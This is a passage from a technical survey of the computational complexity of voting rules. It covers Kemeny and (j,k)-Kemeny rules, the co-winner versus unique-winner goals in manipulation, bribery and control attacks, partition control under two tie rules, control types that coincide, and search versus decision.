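Madarasi finds exactly how much voters must agree for the problems in the table to become easy. Suppose a fixed number q of voters rank the candidates, and for every pair of candidates at least s voters agree on the order. If 3s > 2q, the majority preferences form a ranking, which an algorithm can read off directly. If 3s ≤ 2q, the problems have the same complexity as they do without this agreement condition.

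The easy case follows from counting votes. Suppose a majority prefers a to b, another b to c, and another c to a. A ballot is a ranking and can't contain a cycle, so each of the q voters agrees with at most two of these majorities, and the three together contain at most 2q votes. But if each majority had at least s votes, they would contain at least 3s, which is more than 2q. So there can't be a cycle of three candidates. If every pair has a majority, the absence of such cycles is enough to make the majorities a ranking. This ranking agrees with every majority, so it is the only best one.

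Profile B is exactly on the boundary because each majority has two of the three votes, which is two-thirds. With five voters, the problem is hard if majorities may be as small as 3 to 2, and easy if they are all at least 4 to 1. With 100 voters, it is still hard when every majority is at least 66 to 34, but easy when every majority is at least 67 to 33.

Many elections in the class on the hard side of the boundary are easy to rank. In Profile A, for example, b beats c and both beat a. Two of these majorities are only 4 to 3, but there is no cycle, so b > c > a is the only best ranking. A user should therefore check for cycles first, because only cycles make a Kemeny ranking hard to compute.

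### Changing the number of levels

Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, asks why Kemeny's rule is hard to compute when approval voting, plurality and Borda are easy. All four rules belong to one family and differ only in the number of levels in the votes and in the output.

Let w(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. An output's score is the sum of w(x, y) over all pairs in which it puts x on a higher level than y. The (j, k)-Kemeny rule takes votes with exactly j levels and returns the highest-scoring outputs among those with exactly k levels. If votes and outputs are both strict rankings, this is Kemeny's rule, because the ranking with the most net agreement also has the fewest disagreements.

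| Votes | Output | Resulting rule | Finding a best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | One winner above the rest | Approval voting | polynomial time |
| Two levels | Two levels | Mean rule | polynomial time |
| One favourite above the rest | One winner above the rest | Plurality | polynomial time |
| Strict ranking | One winner above the rest | Borda | polynomial time |
| Strict ranking | Two levels | Borda mean rule | polynomial time |
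| Three levels | Three levels | new | NP-hard |
| Strict ranking | Strict ranking | Kemeny | NP-hard |

The mean rule puts candidates with above-average approval counts on the upper level, and the Borda mean rule is the two-way split by Borda scores described earlier. Zwicker suggests the new rule for a small committee that sorts job applicants into three piles: strong, possible and unsuitable. (*k*-wise Kemeny rules, which Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, study, are unrelated: their k limits the size of the groups of candidates that the distance compares.)

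When votes are strict rankings, choosing one winner directly gives Borda, while taking the top candidate of a best full ranking gives Kemeny. Borda's winner problem is in P, and Kemeny's is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The two rules can elect different candidates, as in the earlier nine-voter example, so computing a Borda winner doesn't always give a Kemeny winner.

Zwicker uses "winner determination" to mean finding the best output, whatever its type, but in most papers on election systems it means deciding whether a given candidate wins.

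### Two-level outputs and winner sets

Zwicker's two-level outputs, like the two-way splits described earlier, must have at least one candidate on each level, so they can't represent an election in which every candidate wins or none does.

Let β(x) be the sum of w(x, y) over all other candidates y. This is a version of the Borda score that ranks candidates in the same order as the usual one, but its values sum to zero. An output with upper level T scores the sum of β(x) over the candidates in T, because each pair inside T contributes w(x, y) + w(y, x) = 0. The best upper level therefore contains the candidates with a positive β, meaning an above-average Borda score.

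Putting all candidates on one level would always score 0. If the Borda scores differ at all, some split does better, so excluding the one-level result changes nothing. If the Borda scores are all equal, every split also scores 0. This happens in Profile B, where the rule returns all six splits as tied outputs but can't return the most natural result, a tie among all three candidates.

The rules that put one winner above the rest fit the winner-set definition better. In Profile B, the Borda version returns three tied outputs, one with a on top, one with b and one with c. Collecting these top candidates gives the usual winner set {a, b, c}. The collected set may contain every candidate, but it is never empty, so no rule of this kind can reproduce Condorcet voting, which sometimes has no winner.

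### Where the hardness begins

The calculation with β also explains why two levels in the output make the problem easy. A cycle among the candidates goes down from the upper level to the lower one as often as it goes back up, so its contributions cancel. The problem is also easy when the votes have two levels, because w(x, y) is then the difference between the approval counts of x and y, and these differences can't form a cycle. The best output then follows the order of the approval counts, and an algorithm only has to decide where to separate the levels.

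Neither argument works when both sides have three levels. If a is on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom, the cycle a → b → c → a goes down twice and up only once. An output can therefore gain from a cycle, and when many cycles overlap, gaining from one may mean losing from another.

Zwicker uses this to prove hardness by a reduction from the three-group version of max cut. Each edge between vertices a and b adds two candidates, x and y, and the cycle a → x → b → y → a, with the same weight on each arrow. If a and b are on the same level, the cycle adds nothing to the score, wherever x and y are. If a and b are on different levels, x and y can be placed so that the cycle goes down twice and up once, which adds the weight of one arrow to the score. The best output therefore divides the original vertices into three groups to maximize the total weight of the edges between groups. Finding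 it is NP-hard, and remains so for any larger fixed number of levels in the output.

The cycles responsible for the hardness need not be visible in the majorities. Any set of margins is the sum of two parts, one consisting of differences in Borda scores and the other made up entirely of cycles. Profile A has no majority cycle, but it has a hidden one:

| Pair | Margin in Profile A | Part from Borda scores | Cyclic part |
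|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| b over c | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| c over a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is the difference in β divided by the number of candidates, where β is −2 for a and c, and 4 for b. The last column is the cycle of Profile B. This cycle is why c beats a head to head although their Borda scores are equal.

If the cyclic part is zero, every rule in the family is easy to compute, and Kemeny's ranking is the order of the Borda scores. A hidden cycle does not make Kemeny's ranking hard to find, because the rule returns the majority order whenever there is one, but it can make the best three-level output hard to find. Zwicker proves that finding this output is NP-hard even when the majorities form a ranking, because the candidates still have to be grouped into levels, and the best grouping depends on the margins.

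This difference also means that the method can't prove that Kemeny's rule is hard, because the method works for elections without visible cycles. Zwicker relies on the 1989 theorem for that proof. It is unknown how much cyclic structure makes the three-level problem hard. Zwicker conjectures, with low confidence, that the problem is easy when the cyclic part is the sum of only one or two simple cycles.

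## Stating the goal of an attack: a winner or the only winner

In an attack problem, someone wants to change the result of an election, and the question is whether they can. If they want a particular ranking, as in some of the manipulation problems above, the goal is clear. If they want candidate p to win and the rule returns a winner set W, the goal could be for p to be a winner (p ∈ W) or the only winner (W = {p}), and some theorems hold for only one of these goals.

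### Manipulation, bribery and control

Complexity papers mostly study three kinds of attack, and assume that the attacker knows every vote.

- In manipulation, a group of voters choose their own ballots to get the result they want.
- In bribery, an outsider may rewrite up to k ballots of their choice. In some versions voters have weights or prices.
- In control, the organiser leaves the ballots alone and changes who takes part or how the election is staged.

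The standard list of control attacks includes adding or deleting up to k candidates, adding or deleting up to k voters, and three ways of partitioning an election into two rounds. It also includes, by accident, adding any number of candidates. The 1992 paper that introduced control set a limit k on deleting candidates, adding voters and deleting voters, but not on adding candidates. Later papers added the limited version and kept the original.

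An attack is constructive if it aims to make p win and destructive if it aims to stop p. With ties possible, that gives four goals:

| | Co-winner version | Unique-winner version |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | p ∈ W | W = {p} |
| Destructive | p ∉ W | W ≠ {p} |

Let W be the set of winners and p the candidate the attack targets. An attack that makes p the only winner (W = {p}) also makes p a winner (p ∈ W), so the first goal is the stronger one. For destructive attacks, the stronger goal is to keep p from winning at all (p ∉ W), since this also keeps p from being the only winner (W ≠ {p}).

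Making p lose (destructive control) can be much easier or much harder than making p win (constructive control). Hemaspaandra and colleagues compared the two for Condorcet voting under the seven attacks of the 1992 paper. In three, including deleting candidates, a fast algorithm finds a constructive attack whenever one exists. Destructive attacks never succeed in these three, because a Condorcet winner remains one when rivals are removed. In the other four, destructive control is easy, and constructive control is either impossible or NP-complete.

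### How each goal took hold

In the 1989 manipulation papers, the goal was to make p one of the winners. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon point out in *Ties Matter* that this amounts to breaking ties in favour of the manipulator's candidate. In the 1992 control paper, the goal was to make p the only winner, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues kept that goal so that readers could compare the results. As far as Carleton and colleagues know, the first control study to cover both goals was one on Llull and Copeland voting, published in full by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009). Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) wrote in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* that the unique-winner goal was probably still more common in control papers. They used it themselves for comparability, but said they preferred the goal of making p one of the winners.

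*Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* gives the main argument for the co-winner goal: the unique-winner goal brings the question of tie-breaking into the definition of winning. The co-winner goal also fits the winner problem better, because with no manipulators the manipulation problem is to decide whether p ∈ W. However, a campaign manager may not be content with a tie, since p could then lose a coin toss. If the real election breaks ties by a fixed list, the right goal depends on p's place in the list.

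The phrase "unique-winner model" has a second meaning. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, in *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties*, use it for election systems that return at most one candidate, so it describes the rule rather than the attacker's goal. The two meanings agree if the rule returns ∅ whenever candidates tie, but differ if it breaks ties by name, because p can then win despite a tie.

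### Copeland voting with three candidates

In Copeland voting, a candidate gets one point for each head-to-head win and α points for each head-to-head tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. In weighted manipulation, a voter of weight w counts as w voters. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008) showed in *Copeland Voting* that with three candidates the complexity of this problem depends on both α and the goal. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015) state in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* that the easy cases are α = 1 for the co-winner goal and every α above 0 for the unique-winner goal.

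| Points for a tie | Make p a winner | Make p the only winner |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 0 < α < 1 | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| α = 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The middle row includes α = ½, the value that Copeland apparently had in mind.

The hard cases come from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers with sum 2K splits into two parts with sum K each. Each number becomes the weight of one manipulator, and there are two honest voters of weight K, one with a > b > p and one with b > a > p. If some manipulator ranks a rival above p, that rival beats p and has at least one point, while p has at most α. If every manipulator puts p first, p ties with both a and b at 2K to 2K and has 2α points. The result then depends on the contest between a and b. If either beats the other, the winner of that contest has 1 + α points,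 which is more than 2α whenever α is below 1. If they tie, all three candidates have 2α points and all three win. So p can be a winner if and only if the manipulators can split their weight evenly between p > a > b and p > b > a.

With weights 1, 2 and 3, they can do this by putting 3 against 1 + 2. Weights 1, 1 and 4 can't be split evenly, so at α = ½ one rival finishes with 1.5 points to p's 1.

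In these elections p is never the only winner, so the unique-winner goal is trivial. In general, suppose that α is above 0 and that all the manipulators put p first, which can only help. If p beats both rivals, p wins alone. If p beats b and ties with a, p has 1 + α points. Since b can then get at most one point, only a can match p, and only by beating b. The manipulators should therefore all vote p > b > a to try to stop a from beating b. The same argument applies with a and b swapped. In every other case some rival has at least as many points as p, whatever the result between a and b. An algorithm therefore has to try only two ballots, p > a > b and p > b > a.

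When α = 0, the case in which p beats b and ties with a becomes hard again. p has one point, and if either rival beats the other, that rival also gets one, so p wins alone only if a and b tie, which is again the partition problem.

All of this depends on the weights, because if every manipulator has weight 1, an algorithm only has to choose how many of them cast each possible ballot.

*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) says that weighted manipulation of Copeland's rule can be solved in polynomial time with three or fewer candidates, while *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) says that it is NP-hard with three. Both statements are correct. The first relies on a theorem for the unique-winner goal with α = ½, and the second assumes that ties go to the manipulators, so their candidate only has to be among the winners.

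Which goal is harder depends on the election system. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) cites a result that, in plurality elections where weighted voters vote one after another, the manipulation problem is polynomial for the co-winner goal but coNP-hard for the unique-winner goal. Under Copeland voting, the co-winner goal is the harder one. Under Schulze's rule, the choice of goal matters little. The same paper shows that a group of unweighted manipulators can make a candidate the only winner exactly when the group with one fewer member can make that candidate a winner. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) gives polynomial-time algorithms for both goals when voters are weighted.

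### Incomplete ballots

The goal also matters when nobody is attacking the election but some preferences are unknown. In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer (2011) examine whether a candidate wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and whether the candidate wins under every way. For most of the rules they study, each question is equally hard to answer whether the goal is to be a winner or the only winner. The exception is plurality with runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first places go on to a second round.

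| Plurality with runoff | c is a winner | c is the only winner |
|---|---|---|
| Under some completion | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Under every completion | coNP-complete | polynomial time |

Xia and Conitzer use parallel-universes tie-breaking, so c is a winner if some way of breaking ties for the runoff places makes c win. Their algorithm for the top left cell tries every possible opponent d and every possible number of first places for c and for d. For each combination, it solves a flow problem in which every ballot sends one unit to a candidate it could rank first. Capacities stop any third candidate from getting more first places than c or d. Another capacity limits how many of the ballots that could rank c above d go to d, so that c gets at least half the votes in the runoff.

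To be the only winner, c has to win every runoff that the ties allow. If c and d are ahead of everyone else, only one runoff is possible, and the same flow method works with slightly tighter limits. The NP-hardness must therefore come from elections in which several candidates tie for a place in the runoff and c has to beat every possible opponent.

The bottom right cell follows from the top left one, since c is the only winner under every completion exactly when no other candidate is a winner under any completion. This step needs a rule that always elects someone, as Xia and Conitzer's definition requires. It fails under Condorcet voting, as in Profile B, where the ballots are complete and neither b nor c wins, but a doesn't win either.

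### Partition control and its two tie rules

The three partition attacks all create a first round, and in each of them all the voters take part in the final.

- In partition of voters, the organiser splits the voters into two groups. Each group votes on all the candidates, and the survivors from both groups meet in the final.
- In run-off partition of candidates, the organiser splits the candidates into two groups. All the voters vote on each group, and the survivors meet in the final.
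- In partition of candidates, only the first group holds an election. Its survivors meet the whole second group, whose members have a bye.

Let W be the set of winners of a first-round election. Under the ties-promote rule, every candidate in W advances to the next round. Under the ties-eliminate rule, a candidate advances only if it is the sole member of W, so if W is empty or has more than one member, nobody advances.

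In Profile A, suppose the organiser puts two of the a > b > c voters with the two b > c > a voters, and the remaining a > b > c voter with the two c > b > a voters. Under plurality, a and b tie in the first group and c wins the second. With ties-promote, all three reach the final and a wins by 3 votes to 2 and 2. With ties-eliminate, only c reaches the final, so c wins.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that the choice between ties-promote and ties-eliminate matters, though the early literature had treated it as unimportant. Under plurality, making p the only winner by partitioning the voters is solvable in polynomial time with ties-eliminate but NP-complete with ties-promote. *Search versus Decision* recommends pairing ties-promote with the co-winner goal and ties-eliminate with the unique-winner goal, so that ties are treated the same way in both rounds. Most papers still report all combinations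 of rule and goal.

Both tie rules use only the winner set, to check who won and whether anyone shared the win. The order of the losers doesn't matter. A ranking that puts the winners above everyone else would not be enough for ties-promote, because it would look the same whether everyone won (W = C) or no one did (W = ∅). For example, if all three candidates of Profile B compete in one first-round election under ties-promote, plurality sends all of them to the final and Condorcet voting sends none.

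Erdélyi and colleagues criticise these models as unrealistic, since the organiser of an election with 100 million voters may put three of them in one group and the rest in the other. Their alternative requires groups of equal size, which can change how an attacker has to divide the voters. Suppose that under plurality with ties-eliminate, p has five first places, a has six and b has three. Without a size limit, the organiser can put all of p's supporters in a group with three of a's. Then p wins that group, a and b tie 3 to 3 in the other, and p is alone in the final. If each group must have seven voters, this plan fails, because only two places remain beside p's five supporters. At least four of a's supporters are then in the other group, and they send a to the final. The organiser has to move one of p's supporters to the other group. Then p wins the first group 4 to 3, a and b tie in the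 second with three votes each to p's one, and p is again alone in the final.

### Control types that are the same problem

The 11 attacks (counting each partition attack twice, once for each tie rule), two directions and two goals give 44 standard control types. These form 946 pairs, of which 322 have the same kind of input and so could be the same problem. Carleton and colleagues established that in exactly seven of these pairs, the two problems have the same answer on every input for every election system. All seven involve stopping p by partitioning the candidates. One pair consists of run-off partition and partition with byes, under ties-promote and the goal p ∉ W. The same two attacks under ties-eliminate, with either goal, give four types that all coincide, which accounts for the other six pairs.

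To prove this, take an election system E under the ties-promote rule, with the goal p ∉ W. Either attack can succeed if and only if some set C′ of candidates contains p and p ∉ E(C′, V).

1. Suppose there is such a set. Put C′ in the first group and everyone else in the second. Then p competes in C′ in the first round, loses, and never reaches the final. This works whether or not the second group has to hold an election.
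2. Suppose an attack succeeds. Then p lost somewhere, either in a first-round election or in the final. Let C′ be the set of candidates in that contest.

The condition on C′ is the same for both attacks, so the answer is the same too. For ties-eliminate, the condition becomes E(C′, V) ≠ {p}, because a candidate who only ties in the first round is also eliminated. A candidate who misses the final is neither a winner nor the only winner, so the choice of goal makes no difference.

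The argument uses only the fact that E assigns a winner set to each set of candidates, so it also holds for approval ballots, for systems that may elect nobody, and for systems whose winners are hard to compute.

It does not extend to ties-promote with the goal W ≠ {p}, because a candidate who ties in C′ goes on to the final and may win there. A plurality election with five voters shows the difference. Two voters rank p > a > b, two rank a > p > b, and one ranks b > p > a. With all three candidates running, p and a tie with 2 votes each. Without b, p beats a by 3 to 2.

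| Can the organiser succeed? | Goal: p ∉ W | Goal: W ≠ {p} |
|---|---|---|
| Run-off partition, ties promote | no | no |
| Partition with byes, ties promote | no | yes |
| Run-off partition, ties eliminate | yes | yes |
| Partition with byes, ties eliminate | yes | yes |

In the second row, the organiser gives everyone a bye, and the tie between p and a stands. Run-off partition with ties-promote gives the organiser no way to keep that tie. If all three candidates start in one group, p and a both advance, b drops out, and p wins the final alone. The other splits also end with p as the only winner. With ties-eliminate, putting everyone in one group removes both p and a in the first round.

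Researchers had been proving some results twice without knowing it. The table that Hemaspaandra and colleagues published in 2005 has separate rows for the two candidate-partition attacks, but the destructive ties-eliminate entries for plurality in those rows, both "resistant", concern the same problem. A proof in the 2009 paper on Copeland voting includes the conditions on C′, but the paper does not conclude that the two problems are the same. *Search versus Decision* drew that conclusion in 2012.

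More pairs can coincide under particular rules. Carleton and colleagues found 14 more for approval voting, one more for veto and none for plurality. To show that the remaining pairs do not coincide, they needed examples with up to seven candidates and 18 votes, some of which they found by computer.

Approval voting has so many because a candidate's count doesn't depend on who else is running. If p has more approvals than anyone else, p wins every contest alone, however the candidates are partitioned. If some rival has at least as many approvals as p, then under ties-promote the strongest rival always reaches the final, so p can't win alone. Stopping p from winning alone is therefore possible exactly when p isn't already the only winner. This removes the difference in the five-vote example. It also adds two types to the group of four, which accounts for nine of the 14 new pairs.

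The extra pair for veto concerns partition of voters with ties-eliminate, where the goals p ∉ W and W ≠ {p} coincide. With at least three candidates, the organiser can always achieve both by choosing two rivals of p, d and e, and putting the voters who veto e in one group and all other voters in a second. Nobody in the first group vetoes d and nobody in the second vetoes e, so p can at best tie in each group and never reaches the final. In Profile A, nobody vetoes b, who is also the Condorcet winner. If the four voters who veto a form one group and the three who veto c form the other, b ties with c in the first and with a in the second, so the final has no candidates and nobody wins.

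### Knowing that an attack exists and finding it

Each of these problems is to decide whether an attack exists, but an attacker needs the attack itself. In nearly all papers that prove an attack problem easy, the algorithm also produces the attack. *Search versus Decision* proves that, if P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, finding an attack can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. The assumption means that some problem has short proofs for both its "yes" and its "no" answers but no fast algorithm. It holds if factoring whole numbers is hard, as cryptographers widely believe.

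The proof uses a 1976 theorem of Allan Borodin and Alan Demers. Under the same assumption, there is a collection B of logical formulas such that a fast algorithm can recognise its members, every member has an assignment that makes it true, and no fast algorithm finds such an assignment for all of them. The election system reads a formula from the last bits of the candidates' names. If the formula isn't in B, nobody wins. If it is, the system reads an assignment from the lower part of each ballot and elects the first choice of every voter whose assignment makes the formula true, so there may be several winners.

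With one manipulator, deciding whether p can win is easy. If the formula is in B, the answer is yes, because a suitable assignment exists and the manipulator can write it on a ballot with p on top. But the assignment can be read off such a ballot, so a fast way to find the ballot would also be a fast way to find the assignment, which the theorem rules out. The winner problem for this system is in P because checking a given assignment is fast.

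This system is artificial and depends on the candidates' names, so it isn't evidence that any familiar rule behaves this way. But it shows that "the manipulation problem is in P" doesn't by itself mean that manipulators can find which ballots to cast. Similar constructions work for 12 of the 26 combinations of attack and direction the paper lists, including bribery and every form of partition of voters.

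For the other 14, including all additions and deletions, a fast way to decide whether an attack can succeed always gives a fast way to find one that does. Destructive run-off partition with ties-promote is an example. If the organiser can stop p, we remove any other candidate whose removal still lets the organiser stop p, and repeat until there is no such candidate. By the condition on C′ from the earlier proof, p must then lose among exactly the candidates who remain, since no smaller set works. These candidates form the first group. In Profile A under plurality, a can be stopped, and still can be after we remove b, but not after we remove c as well. The first group is therefore {a, c}, where a loses by 4 to 3. With m candidates, this method needs at most about m²/2 yes-or-no decisions.

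Two identical decision problems could differ in how hard their solutions are to find. "Does n have a prime factorisation?" and "Is there a number equal to n?" both have the answer yes for every whole number above 1, but only the second has an obvious solution. In a separate paper, Carleton and colleagues prove that the known pairs of identical control types don't differ in this way, provided that one can determine winners. To convert a run-off partition that stops p into a partition with byes that also stops p, one computes the winners of the two first-round elections and the final, finds the contest p lost, and makes the candidates in that contest the first group. The conversion in the other direction works in the same way. For plurality, veto and approval voting, the conversion takes polynomial time. For Dodgson's rule it needs an oracle, because finding the contest p lost means solving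 the winner problem.
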